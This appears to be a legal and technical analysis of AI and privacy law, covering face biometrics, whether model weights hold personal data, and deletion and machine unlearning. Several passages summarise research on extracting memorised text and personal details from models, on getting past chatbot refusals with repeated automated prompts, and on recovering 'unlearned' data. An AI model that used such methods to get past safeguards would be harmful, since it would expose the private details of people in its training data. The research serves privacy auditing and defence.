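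Users of Lensa, an app that turns selfies into painted portraits, sued its developer, Prisma Labs, under BIPA in 2023, alleging that it had used face geometry to train its software. The judge sent the dispute to private arbitration because the users had accepted terms that required it. Arbitration clauses do not help developers of web datasets, because the people whose photos were scraped have not accepted such terms.

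Companies outside AI development are also still being sued over face tools. On 10 July 2026 the Seventh Circuit revived a claim against Gunnar Optiks, an eyewear seller that offers a virtual try-on, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers in DiCello Levitt's *Seventh Circuit Revives Illinois Biometric Privacy Class Action Against Gunnar Optiks* (2026). The decision only lets the case continue. In Quebec, a photographer wants to bring a class action against Clearview for copyright infringement. That claim avoids biometric law, but it protects photographers rather than the people they photograph.

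### How strong the defences are

#### "The photographs were public"

BIPA has no exception for public photographs, and in 2022 an Illinois judge let the BIPA claims against Clearview continue even though the company relied on such photographs. Under the GDPR, developers can cite the Article 9 exception for data that people have manifestly made public, but a person who posts a portrait has not published the faceprint that a company later computes from it. The EDPB takes this view in its guidelines on police use of face recognition.

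The Alberta case had the same outcome for a different reason. The province's law has an exception for some publicly available information, but the commissioner had also found that Clearview lacked a reasonable purpose for collecting the images, and the courts upheld that finding. Public availability is a much stronger defence in American states without a biometric law, as the Seventh Circuit's remarks on unjust enrichment show.

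#### "We do not identify anyone"

This defence has become considerably stronger. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a man without a Facebook account alleged that Facebook had scanned his face in his friends' photographs. The Ninth Circuit held that BIPA covers only identifiers that can identify a person, and it ruled for Meta because the numbers Facebook computed for non-users could not identify them. In the same month a judge in Illinois dismissed a suit against X over PhotoDNA, software that finds known abuse material by turning whole images into codes, because the codes did not describe the geometry of a face.

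It is hard to say when data cannot identify someone. A face template with no name attached can still identify a person once someone has a second photograph to compare it with. Facebook avoided liability partly because it did not keep the face data it computed for non-users. A developer that stores templates in a dataset could not make that argument, whatever it intended to do with them.

#### "Scanning public faces is free speech"

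Clearview argued that the First Amendment protects its analysis of public photographs. In 2021 the Illinois state judge in the ACLU's case accepted that making faceprints has some protection, because people must collect information before they can speak about it. But BIPA restricts a method of collection regardless of any message, so the judge applied a moderately strict test, which BIPA passed. The federal judge in Chicago reached a similar result in 2022. Clearview settled before an appeals court could decide the question.

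The free speech argument would be more persuasive from a news organisation trying to identify someone at a public event than from a company that sells face searches. In Alberta, the lower court held in 2025 that the province's narrow definition of public sources restricted expression too much, but it still upheld the order against Clearview. Free speech may therefore limit how broadly a privacy law can restrict ordinary scraping, but still not protect a face search engine.

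### Blurred faces and models that only learn what faces look like

Blurring faces reduces the risk under biometric law, but the GDPR still applies to the photograph. The CommonPool audit also showed that a detector can miss many faces, which leaves them unblurred.

Blurring faces can create legal risk because software has to find a face before it can hide it. In 2023 a federal judge in California allowed a BIPA suit over YouTube's face-blurring tool to proceed. *Zellmer* has weakened such claims, because a program that records only where a face is normally cannot identify the person. Developers can reduce the remaining risk by using a detector that computes no template and deleting its output after blurring. They should be careful about publishing any output they keep. The coordinates that CommonPool supplies with each image are far from a faceprint, but IBM's detailed measurements were much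 closer.

Training an image generator adjusts the model's weights so that it learns from millions of examples how eyes, noses and mouths usually fit together. The developer need not make a separate template of anyone's face. On current case law, such training probably does not involve a "scan of face geometry" under BIPA or processing for the purpose of unique identification under Article 9 of the GDPR. The EU's AI Act draws a similar line. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that build face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures, but under the European Commission's guidelines the ban does not cover scraping to train a model that generates pictures of fictitious people.

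The argument that a model only learns what faces look like is weaker if the model can recognise people. A model trained on photographs with names in the captions may learn to name a person in a new picture. It then does much the same thing as a face search engine, at least for people who appear often in the data, even though nobody set out to compute templates. Under the GDPR, a developer that offers this as a feature would be identifying people by their faces. Under Texas law, using the system to identify specific individuals ends the exemption for AI training. A developer that wants to rely on the argument should therefore test whether its model can name private people from their faces, and train it to refuse.

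| What the developer does | GDPR | Illinois BIPA | Texas law |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trains a generator on portraits, without templates** | Personal data, but probably not biometric | Probably not covered | Exempt |
| **Detects faces in order to blur them** | Personal data, but probably not biometric | Probably not covered | Probably exempt if part of AI training |
| **Publishes detailed face measurements with the photographs** | Biometric if they allow identification; Article 9 applies if that is the purpose | Covered if they can identify people and the conduct is mainly in Illinois | Depends on the use |
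| **Sells a face search engine** | Article 9 applies, and the AI Act bans building its database by untargeted scraping | Covered, subject to the same territorial limit | Covered |

None of this decides whether people can object to a generator that reproduces their likeness, which is a question about what a model produces.

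## Whether a trained model contains personal data

A developer can delete its training set after training, but it keeps the model's weights and often passes them on. If the weights are personal data, anyone who stores a copy is processing personal data. For example, a hospital that downloads a free language model to summarise doctors' letters would need a legal basis for keeping the file and would have to answer requests from people in the training data who were never its patients. It would also have to check how the developer trained the model, which is likely to take considerable effort, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* If the weights are not personal data, the hospital's duties cover only what its staff type in and what the model returns.

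California settled a similar question by statute in 2024. The GDPR does not mention models, and the CJEU does not appear to have ruled on whether they contain personal data as of December 2026. Under the GDPR, the answer for now depends on regulators' papers and technical evidence.

### Hamburg's argument that a model stores no personal data

In its discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), Hamburg's data protection authority argues that trained language models do not contain personal data. Software cuts the training text into tokens, so the name Mia Müller becomes four fragments: "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training then adjusts numbers that make some fragments more likely to follow others. After "Mü", the fragment "ller" is usually more likely than "he", which would make "Mühe", the German word for effort. In the authority's view, these numbers describe how people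 write German, and the model has no entry for any particular Mia Müller.

The GDPR covers information that relates to a person. The CJEU has found such a relation in IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, all of which point to a particular person or to something that person owns. The authority argues that fragments of words and the numbers that link them do not. If it is right, the weights do not relate to anyone, so it does not matter who could identify someone or how.

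The authority also argues that extracting training data from a model does not show that the model contains personal data. Some output may match the training data by coincidence. Under EU law, a way of identifying people counts only if it is lawful and takes proportionate effort, and extraction takes expertise and access to the training data to confirm a match. Researchers who spent only $200 on queries to ChatGPT still had to compare the results with nine terabytes of text. Breaking through a developer's safeguards may also be a crime in Germany. Denmark's authority reached a similar conclusion in 2023, when it compared a model to a statistical report.

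On this view, data protection law does not apply to storing a language model, and nobody can demand access to or deletion from the model itself. The GDPR still applies to the training, the prompts and the output.

Hamburg is right about most of the training data. Meta trained the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 200 for every weight, so the model cannot contain most of that text word for word. The argument that a model holds only fragments with no meaning of their own is much weaker, because the letters in an ordinary text file also mean nothing individually, and their order carries the information. A large model predicts each token from thousands of earlier ones, so it can learn that a certain telephone number follows a certain name and address.

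In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German court rejected similar reasoning in copyright law, finding that text memorised in a model's weights can be an infringing copy. The ruling was under appeal when *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) described it. Copyright law has its own definitions, but if weights can contain a copy of a song, it seems they could also contain someone's address.

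### The EDPB's test

The EDPB rejected Hamburg's general claim in December 2024, five months after the paper appeared. According to Opinion 28/2024, information can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and it can relate to a person even if its technical form hides the connection. Some models can never be anonymous because their purpose is to supply information about people in the training data. One example is a model trained on recordings of a person to imitate their voice.

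For any other model, the risk of extraction or accidental disclosure must be insignificant for every person in the training data. Authorities should consider all the means reasonably likely to be used by the developer or anyone else, including people who were never supposed to have the model. Relevant factors include the cost and time involved, the other information an attacker could get, and how the developer released the model. An unknown number of people can attack a public model with unknown methods, so it may need tougher tests than one that only employees can use. If an authority cannot confirm from the developer's documents that the anonymisation works, it can find that the developer has breached its duty of accountability.

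Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) go further in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*. They argue that all large language models memorise some training data, so a model trained on personal data memorises personal data too. The conclusion doesn't strictly follow, since a model might memorise only song lyrics and legal boilerplate, but it is very likely true of a large model trained on data about millions of people. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), also says that language models can reproduce personal information word for word, so German authorities disagree.

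The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) takes an intermediate position, arguing that a model contains only the few personal details that appeared often enough in its training data for it to memorise them, and that a prompt works like the key to a code. Whether anyone is reasonably likely to use that key depends on the application. A public chatbot often receives questions about private people, while a model that sorts invoices seldom does.

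### Personal data for one holder but not for another

In September 2025 the CJEU confirmed in *EDPS v SRB* that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors. It replaced the names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, but kept the means to link the codes to people. The court held that coded data is not automatically personal for a recipient that has no realistic way to identify anyone. The SRB still had to tell the shareholders and creditors who would receive their comments, because the comments were personal data for the SRB when it collected them.

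A company that downloads a model could try to use this judgment. It might say that it has no training data, no expertise in extraction and no interest in the people concerned. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft of 7 July 2026, leave limited room for that argument:

- If a company is reasonably likely to pass data to someone who may be able to identify people, the data is personal for the company too.
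- A dataset is anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for everyone in it.
- A lack of motive is a poor argument, because motives change and people can also identify someone by accident.
- A contractual ban, such as a licence term against extracting training data, does not count as a legal prohibition.
- Even a legal prohibition does not help if there is evidence that people ignore it.

The last rule weakens Hamburg's point about German criminal law, at least for models that anyone in the world can download. The EDPB also expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of identifying people, and data that was once anonymous can become personal again as techniques improve.

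The table applies the draft to five holders.

| Who holds the model? | Likely position |
|---|---|
| **Developer that keeps the training set** | Weakest claim to anonymity, since it can check any output against the original |
| **Company that downloads a public model** | Personal data if the company, or someone likely to get the file from it, could extract anyone's details |
| **Cloud provider that stores the model for that company** | Same as its customer |
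| **Customer that only sends prompts to a developer's service** | Does not hold the weights, so its duties concern the prompts and answers |
| **Heating firm with an internal model that predicts boiler faults from service records** | Anonymous if tests find no trace of any household and access stays restricted |

#### Information about a person and information about people in general

Under the draft guidelines, data can safely count as anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data about that person, or infer anything specific and meaningful about them. Data that fails any of these tests is not automatically personal, but the holder has to investigate further.

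The inference test matters most for AI models, and the EDPB explains it with a thought experiment. Suppose a developer trains a model twice, once on the full dataset and once without any data about a man named John Smith. Someone then asks both models about his health. If their answers are equally accurate, the answers draw on information about people in general and do not make the model personal data about him. If only the first model answers correctly, its weights contain information about him.

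In the experiment in which GPT-4 inferred facts about Reddit users, the users' comments were in the prompt, and the model needed only general knowledge, such as where drivers make hook turns, to make the inferences. The results therefore don't show that GPT-4's weights contained data about those users.

Retraining a large model for each person would be far too expensive. A developer can instead retrain small models, or use a training method that mathematically limits how much one person's data can change the model.

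#### The proposed Article 25a

In its Digital Omnibus, the European Commission proposed writing the relative approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data. Information would not be personal for an organisation that could not identify anyone from it, even if a later recipient could. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor criticised the change, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Council's October 2026 position keeps the existing definition, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

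A new Article 25a retains part of the idea for pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names and someone keeps the key separately. According to Cornelißen, such data would not be personal for a third party that cannot identify the people behind it. If the third party gives the data to someone who can, it is again processing personal data. Companies that process data on a controller's behalf would always be subject to the GDPR. The EDPB would have to explain what pseudonymisation and anonymisation require in practice. An earlier compromise version, numbered Article 29a, would also have moved part of the GDPR's recitals on identifiability into the binding text, according to the Council of the EU.

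Article 25a would mainly affect developers that buy training data. A company could buy chat logs with codes in place of names and treat them as anonymous if it couldn't work out who wrote them. If it then published a model that had memorised some of the logs, the seller might recognise its own customers in the output, and the release could count as processing personal data.

It is less clear whether the article would cover the weights themselves. VISCHER compares a prompt to a key, which suggests that it might. But pseudonymisation works because the holder does not have the key, whereas anyone who can run a model can write a prompt.

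### What researchers have extracted from models

In work published in 2021, Carlini and colleagues became the first to extract personal details from a large language model. They generated 600,000 passages with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, selected 1,800 that looked memorised, and confirmed that 604 came from the training data. Of these, 46 named individuals outside news reports and 32 contained contact details. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues found a way to make ChatGPT stop responding in its usual conversational style, and recovered more than 10,000 training passages for about $200. Of the output samples they checked, 16.9% contained memorised personal details.

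Image generators also memorise training images, though apparently less often. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion on the 350,000 most duplicated images in its training data and obtained about 100 near-copies, more than half of which showed a recognisable person.

According to *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025), a model reproduces more of its training data when the researcher supplies more of the preceding text. The size of the model and repetition in the training data also affect how much it reproduces.

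#### Books from commercial chatbots

Developers have since added filters and trained their chatbots to refuse requests for memorised text. Ahmed and colleagues tested how well these measures work on four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking until it refused or reached the end. If a model refused at the start, they tried automated variations of the request. They counted only long passages that matched the book almost word for word. The table shows the results for the first Harry Potter novel.

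| Model | Share of the book recovered | Attempts needed to overcome the first refusal |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | 95.8% | 258 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 76.8% | None |
| **Grok 3** | 70.3% | None |
| **GPT-4.1** | 4.0% | 5,179 |

The settings differed between models, so these figures are not a ranking. Most of the experiments on 11 copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. The researchers told the companies about the problem, and after 90 days the method still worked on some of the systems. All four companies have since released newer models, whose rates may be higher or lower.

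The experiment shows that weights can contain very long texts and that refusals do not remove them. But a famous novel appears on the web many times, in whole or in part, while a private person's address may appear once. The rates for books are therefore a poor estimate of the risk to that person.

#### Telephone numbers and email addresses

Subramani and colleagues searched the Pile for personal data and tested whether Pythia, a family of open research models trained on that dataset, had memorised such details. They took 483 email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses from the Pile, gave each model the text just before each item, and checked whether it completed the item exactly. The model with 6.9 billion weights did so for 13.6% of the items, and the smallest, with 160 million weights, for 2.7%.

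A few of these successes may be guesses, since a model can often infer an email address from a name and an employer. It can't infer a telephone number that way, so a model that completes one correctly has almost certainly memorised it. This is strong evidence against the claim that weights never contain personal data, but weaker evidence of a practical risk, because anyone who already has the preceding text usually has the number too. Pythia also dates from 2023, is small by current standards, and was not trained to refuse such requests, so the results do not show how often a current chatbot would disclose a number to an ordinary user.

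### What a membership test shows

A membership test estimates whether a particular text was in the training set, usually from how confidently the model predicts it. If a developer trained a model only on posts by people with an illness, showing that someone's post was in the training set reveals that they have the illness. If the training set was a general web crawl, membership shows only that the developer copied a page.

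A test for whether a text was in the training set can be much better than chance and still be wrong about most of the texts it flags. Suppose a test flags 1% of the texts that were in the training set and 0.1% of those that were not, and that 1 in 100 of the texts under suspicion was in the set. Out of 100,000 texts, 1,000 were in the set and 99,000 were not. The test flags 10 of the first group and 99 of the second, so only 10 of its 109 flags, about 9%, are correct. A flag therefore raises the probability that a text was used from 1% to about 9%, which is far from proof.

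A flag is much more likely to be correct when the starting probability is higher. If half of the suspected texts were in the training set, 91% of the same test's flags would be correct. A person who knows that a developer scraped a certain forum therefore has a much stronger case than one who knows nothing about the developer's sources.

Tests of whether a text was in a large language model's training set are often weak. Hayes and colleagues (2025) ran a compute-intensive version that compares the model with many others trained for the purpose. Given one text from the training set and one from outside it, the test scored the training text higher less than 70% of the time in practical settings, compared with 50% for guessing.

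A claimant also has to know how often the test flags texts that the developer never used. Zhang and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024), which the EDPB's opinion cites, that outsiders usually can't measure this because they have no copy of the model trained without the text. A website owner who plans ahead can avoid the problem by generating 1,000 random strings, publishing one at random, and later testing which of them the model was most likely trained on. If the model wasn't trained on the published string, the test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking it. People can't do this for data that is already online.

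A negative result is no better as a defence. The test in the example misses 99% of the texts that the developer did use.

### What a developer can offer as proof

#### Deduplication

Removing repeated passages from the training data costs developers little. Lee and colleagues found in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2022) that it reduced the rate at which models produced memorised text by a factor of ten. A deduplication report shows that the developer took a sensible precaution, but it doesn't show that the model is anonymous. Software that removes identical passages may keep 50 differently worded pages that all give the same person's address. Carlini and colleagues also found that GPT-2 had memorised some passages that appeared in only one training document.

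#### Differential privacy

Differential privacy provides a mathematical limit on what a model can reveal about any one training record. The developer limits how much each record can change the weights during training and adds random noise. Let M be the training procedure, D a dataset, D′ the same dataset with one record removed or added, and S any set of possible resulting models. The procedure is differentially private if the following always holds:

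P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can affect the result, and delta (δ) is a tiny allowance for exceptions. At ε = 0 and δ = 0, the record would make no difference. The comparison closely resembles the EDPB's thought experiment about John Smith, except that it concerns one record, which may not include all of a person's data.

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights trained this way from the start. Its guarantee treats each sequence of 1,024 tokens as one record, with an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about 1 in 9 billion. Since e² is about 7.4, a membership test that flags 0.1% of non-members can flag at most about 0.74% of members. The test in the earlier example, which flagged 1%, could not do that well against VaultGemma. Someone who thought there was a 1% chance that a particular sequence was in the training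 data could raise that estimate to about 7% at most by testing the model. Google also prompted the model with 50-token excerpts from training passages and detected no tendency to continue them word for word.

This is the strongest evidence a developer can offer, because it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. It still falls short of proving that a model is anonymous:

- **It protects sequences, not people.** If someone's details appear in five sequences, ε for that person can reach 10. The limiting factor e^ε is then about 22,000, which is hardly a limit.
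- **It covers only the training it describes.** If a customer later trains the model further on its own files by ordinary means, those files have no protection.
- **It reduces quality.** Google compared VaultGemma's usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier, which helps explain why developers of leading chatbots do not train this way.

No regulator has set a value of ε below which the likelihood of identification counts as insignificant. A developer therefore has to explain what the value it chose means for a person whose details appear on several pages.

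#### Red-team results

In red-teaming, testers attack a model on the developer's behalf and report what they recover. Under the EDPB's opinion, passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence of resistance to those attacks only. The result can also depend on the number of attempts. In the book experiment, a red team that stopped after 1,000 variations would have recorded GPT-4.1 as resistant, although the attack succeeded after 5,179.

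Tests that recover no personal data can still miss rare disclosures. If testers make 100,000 representative attempts and recover nothing, the true success rate could be about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, ten million similar prompts a day would lead to about 300 daily disclosures. A useful report therefore gives the number and type of attempts, who made them, and whether the testers could check matches against the training data. The EDPB wants similar details in the developer's documentation, as well as the ratio of training data to parameters. That ratio is an average, so it doesn't show which passages the model memorised.

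Developers that publish their weights cannot rely on output filters, and the EDPB wants authorities to consider direct access to the model as well. Outsiders can also modify the model. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) found that further training can make language models recall copyrighted books word for word. To prove its model anonymous, a developer would have to show that similar changes do not make the model recall anyone's personal details. Few developers of large general models could do that, so they and the companies that download their models should assume that the GDPR applies to the weights.

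## Requests to delete personal data from datasets and models

People can ask a controller to erase their personal data, and if the GDPR applies to a model's weights, the request can cover the model as well as the dataset. Removing what a model learned from a page is much harder than deleting the page from a dataset, which is routine once someone has found it. Regulators currently accept some substitutes for removing the data from the model.

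### From Google Spain to Article 17

The right to be forgotten began as a right over search results. In 1998 the Spanish newspaper La Vanguardia printed notices of a property auction to recover the social security debts of Mario Costeja González, and more than ten years later a Google search for his name still led to them. In *Google Spain* (2014) the CJEU held that a search engine operator is a controller and must remove links from the results for a person's name if the information is inadequate, irrelevant, out of date or excessive. The operator can keep the links if the public's interest in finding the information is stronger, for instance because the person has a role in public life. The newspaper could keep the notices on its website even if Google had to remove the links to them.

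Article 17 of the GDPR applies the right to every controller. A person needs one of six grounds:

| Ground | Example from AI training |
|---|---|
| **The controller no longer needs the data for its purpose** | A corpus that a developer keeps after it has stopped using it |
| **The person withdraws consent, and no other legal basis applies** | A volunteer who recorded their voice for a speech model |
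| **The person successfully objects** | Someone described on a scraped page |
| **The processing was unlawful** | Health data without an Article 9 exception |
| **EU or national law requires erasure** | Records past a legal time limit |
| **An online service collected the data with a child's consent** | A teenager's chats with an app |

The controller can refuse to delete data that it needs for freedom of expression and information, a duty or public task under EU or national law, public health, legal claims, or archiving, research and statistics that erasure would seriously impair. The cost of deletion is not one of these exceptions. The controller has a month to respond, or three if the request is complex.

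Many controllers struggle with deletion requests even for ordinary databases. In 2025, 32 data protection authorities jointly investigated how controllers handle these requests, and 764 controllers answered their questions. According to the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as average, and half raised concerns about data left in backups. Some controllers masked only part of the data and treated that as anonymisation. Some online newspapers cited freedom of expression without documenting how they had weighed it against the person's interests.

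### Deletion in California

The CCPA's right to delete is narrower than the GDPR's right to erasure because it covers only personal information that a business collected from the consumer. A Californian can ask a chatbot provider to delete her conversations, but she has no such right against a developer that scraped a page about her. A business normally has 45 days to respond to a request.

California's Delete Act of 2023 fills part of this gap. It covers data brokers, which *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (CalPrivacy, 2026) describes as businesses that gather and sell personal information people did not give them directly. In January 2026 the California Privacy Protection Agency, which now uses the name CalPrivacy, opened the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). It lets a resident send one request to more than 600 brokers. Over 325,000 people had signed up by July.

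Data brokers have had to process requests made through California's deletion platform, DROP, since 1 August 2026. According to TechInformed, they must download the list of requests at least every 45 days, then act on the requests and report within another 45 days. A broker that cannot resolve a request must at least stop selling the person's data, according to JD Supra's *California’s Deletion Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP) is Live*. It must also keep a suppression list so that it does not collect the data again. CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) confirmed in October that brokers were processing requests. The agency plans to review the results of the first 90 days, according to Manatt's *California’s First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live* (2026).

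For AI training, the platform mainly reduces what brokers can sell to developers in future. A deletion request extends to a broker's contractors, but not to a developer that has already bought the data. It also doesn't cover information that the government makes public or data that a company collected from its own users, as Digital Watch's *California launches DROP tool to erase data broker records* notes. A developer that scrapes data only for its own training isn't a broker, because it doesn't sell the data. It might become one if licensing a model that can output personal information counts as a sale, but that argument is untested.

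### One request, from the website to the stored corpus

Suppose a translator in Lyon discovers that an agency she left years ago still has an image of her CV on its website. The CV gives her address and telephone number and mentions her epilepsy.

The agency is the easiest to deal with. It must delete the CV because it no longer needs it. Because it made the data public, it must also take reasonable steps to tell other controllers that she wants their links and copies erased, though it probably doesn't know which crawlers visited. Common Crawl may also hold a copy, and she has to ask it separately. The Atlantic reported in November 2025 that Common Crawl's archives seemed not to have changed after publishers asked for removals, and that its director said nothing can be deleted from files in its format.

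The second place is a published dataset such as CommonPool. Once the agency deletes the picture, new users can't download it, but CommonPool's table still contains the caption and the image's address, either of which may include her name. People who downloaded the picture earlier still have it. The curator should delete the entry and publish a new version. LAION's critics were told that a curator does not host the images. That is a poor answer under the GDPR, because the CJEU made Google remove links to auction notices that it did not host.

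Under Article 19 the curator must also tell everyone who received the data about the deletion, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. It is usually impossible for a dataset that anyone can download anonymously. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), guidance from the French data protection authority, therefore recommends logging downloads and writing a duty to apply later deletions into the dataset's licence. Curators have to do this before release because they can't trace unlogged downloads afterwards.

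The third place is the developer's stored corpus, where the main difficulty is finding her data. The CNIL accepts that a developer need not keep identifying details only to answer requests. If the developer cannot find her data, she can supply the image, a username or the address of the page. The CNIL suggests that developers index the addresses of the pages they scrape. CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), an earlier version of the guidance, required scrapers to keep the address of every page. The current version does not, so a developer may be able to give her only a general list of its sources.

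If a person asks a developer to delete an image of her CV, a search for her telephone number would also find copies on pages she doesn't know about, provided the developer has extracted the text from its images. The developer should then delete the entry from the corpus, its backups and any processed versions, and prevent the next crawl from adding the CV again. It can do this by storing a hash of the image or number, which avoids keeping a readable list of people who requested deletion.

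Her grounds for deletion depend on the part of the CV. She never made her epilepsy public, so the developer probably has no Article 9 exception for it and must delete it without weighing its own interests against hers. To have her address deleted, she has to object and give reasons. The developer could then refuse only on compelling grounds, which it is unlikely to have for one CV among billions of items.

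### What a developer can do to the model

When a person asks a developer to delete her data from a model, the developer first has to find out whether the model has retained anything about her. The CNIL recommends searching the training data for her details, if the developer still has the data, and then prompting the model to see whether it reproduces them. The developer may also ask her for prompts that reveal them. If the developer can't tell whether the model has memorised her details, it should tell her so. If the model reproduces them, the developer has four options.

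#### Retraining the whole model

The developer can delete the CV from the corpus and train a new model from scratch, so that nothing in the new weights comes from the CV. Meta reported using about 7 million hours of chip time to train the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1, which at an assumed $2 an hour comes to $14 million. A developer is unlikely to spend that on a single request, but if it collected 10,000 requests before retraining, it would spend $1,400 on each.

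Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that even retraining does not guarantee what a model will output. If another page in the corpus gives the translator's number, the retrained model may learn it from there. It may also correctly guess her email address from her name and employer.

#### Retraining one shard

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) proposed splitting the training data into parts, called shards, and training a separate model on each. The system combines the models' answers by vote. Each item is in only one shard, so deleting it requires retraining only that shard's model.

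With 100 equal shards, retraining one takes 1% of the original work. The developer can reduce this further by feeding each shard to its model in slices and storing the weights before adding each slice. It can then restart from the last version not trained on the deleted item. On average this repeats about two thirds of the shard's training, or about 1/150 of the original work. The developer also has to delete the stored versions that were trained on the item.

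The saving shrinks quickly when requests arrive in batches. If k requests each concern one randomly placed item, they affect an average of 100 × (1 − 0.99^k) of the 100 shards. The table does not include the extra saving from slices.

| Requests in a batch | Shards to retrain | Saving compared with full retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100-fold |
| 10 | About 10 | About 10-fold |
| 100 | About 63 | About 1.6-fold |
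| 300 | About 95 | Almost none |

This agrees with the paper, in which sharding stopped helping at about three requests per shard. A deletion request from a person whose details appear on five pages may also affect five shards.

Accuracy falls because each model is trained on so little data. With 20 shards, accuracy in Bourtoule and colleagues' tests fell by less than two percentage points on simple tasks, but by 19.45 points on ImageNet, a large image classification test. They reduced that loss to about two points by starting from a model already trained on other data, but this helps only if the starting model wasn't trained on the deleted item. A language model trained on 15 trillion tokens would have to be replaced by 100 models trained on 150 billion tokens each, half of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. No leading chatbot developer is known to train this way.

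#### Approximate unlearning

In approximate unlearning, the developer adjusts the finished weights instead of training again. This requires a forget set, here the translator's details, and usually a retain set of other texts. A common method, gradient ascent, raises the model's error on the forget set, reversing what ordinary training does. The developer typically maximises F + λR, where F is the average error on the forget set, R measures how well the model still handles the retain set, and λ sets the balance between them. Other methods train the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the forget set. These methods take a tiny fraction of the computation needed for retraining, but the developer can't be sure that the information is gone.

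#### Output filters

A filter blocks or masks personal details in the system's answers before the user sees them, but leaves the model's weights unchanged. The CNIL prefers general rules, such as masking private telephone numbers in every answer, to a blacklist of people who have made requests, because a gap in the output can reveal who is on the list. In late 2024 ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer", which OpenAI blamed on an internal tool that had flagged the name by mistake. Users soon found other names with the same effect, some belonging to people who had publicly complained about ChatGPT's answers. Blocking a name also affects everyone else who has it.

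### What researchers recovered after unlearning

The first widely used tests of unlearning methods date from 2024. For TOFU, researchers invented 200 authors, trained a model on 20 questions about each, and then used an unlearning method to try to remove some of them. The method passes if a statistical test finds no clear difference between the resulting model and one never trained on those authors. This is a weak standard, since the test may miss a real difference. MUSE, also from 2024, added a membership test. It tried eight methods on news articles and Harry Potter books. Only one avoided serious leaks in the membership test, and many made the model worse at other tasks.

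Later researchers found other ways to recover information from unlearned models. Zhang and colleagues (2025) stored an unlearned model's weights with less numerical precision, a common way to save memory, and the share of "forgotten" knowledge it retained rose from 21% to 83%. Deeb and Roger (2025) trained unlearned models on some of the removed facts and recovered 88% of the original accuracy on the others.

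Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested unlearning on personal data. They invented 400 people, each with a birth year, blood type, Canadian postcode and social insurance number, trained two models to memorise these details, and applied five unlearning methods. One method seemed perfect for postcodes because it made the correct answer so unlikely that the model responded with nonsense. The researchers still recovered almost 97% of the postcode characters by allowing only letters or digits where the format requires them and always choosing the least likely one.

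Training the model to refuse appeared to hide 82% of birth years, but the figure fell to 3% once the researchers ruled out refusals. The NPO method did better, though it still left traces of the postcodes. Lowering the model's numerical precision recovered little of the deleted data by itself, so Zhang's result does not apply to every kind of data. A model trained without the deleted details had nothing to recover.

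The postcode result comes from only five people. The researchers had the models' weights and knew the format of the answers, and the models learned the details in a short extra round of training rather than from a web crawl. An ordinary chatbot user could not run this attack, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model could.

Some failures of unlearning can be detected without access to a model's weights. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) applied unlearning in English to a Llama 3 model. The model passed the TOFU test in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed when asked the same questions in Hindi script. The study used one unlearning method and fictional facts, but a developer that tests only in French still can't assure someone who requested deletion that their details are gone.

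How well unlearning works also depends on the type of information. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) found that, after unlearning, models that handle images and text could still reveal a person's medication in 98.67% of cases and nationality in 82.67%, but an address in only 32% and an ID number in 30.67%. The result for medication is a serious weakness for someone whose main worry is a health condition. Many people share a nationality or take the same medicine, so those answers still appear in the model's data about other people and are easier to guess. Some models that no longer answered "What is this person's address?" could still work out whose address it was.

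### What regulators accept and what companies offer

Regulators do not yet treat approximate unlearning as proof of erasure. In its draft guidelines on scraping, the EDPB acknowledges that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. It expects them to consider unlearning in the longer term, in addition to output filters. Unlearning may replace filters or retraining if it can one day guarantee the deletion of specific data. Privacy World's *Regulating the irreversible* (2026) welcomes the EDPB's acknowledgement but objects that it has not always adjusted its requirements accordingly.

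The CNIL regards retraining as the most effective response to a deletion request and lets developers handle requests in batches at the next scheduled training run. If that run is more than three months away, developers can use filters in the meantime. Where retraining would be disproportionate, they can use filters instead if they show that the filters are effective and that users can't get around them. This is more lenient towards developers than the 2024 version, which asked for retraining whenever it was proportionate and did not mention filters.

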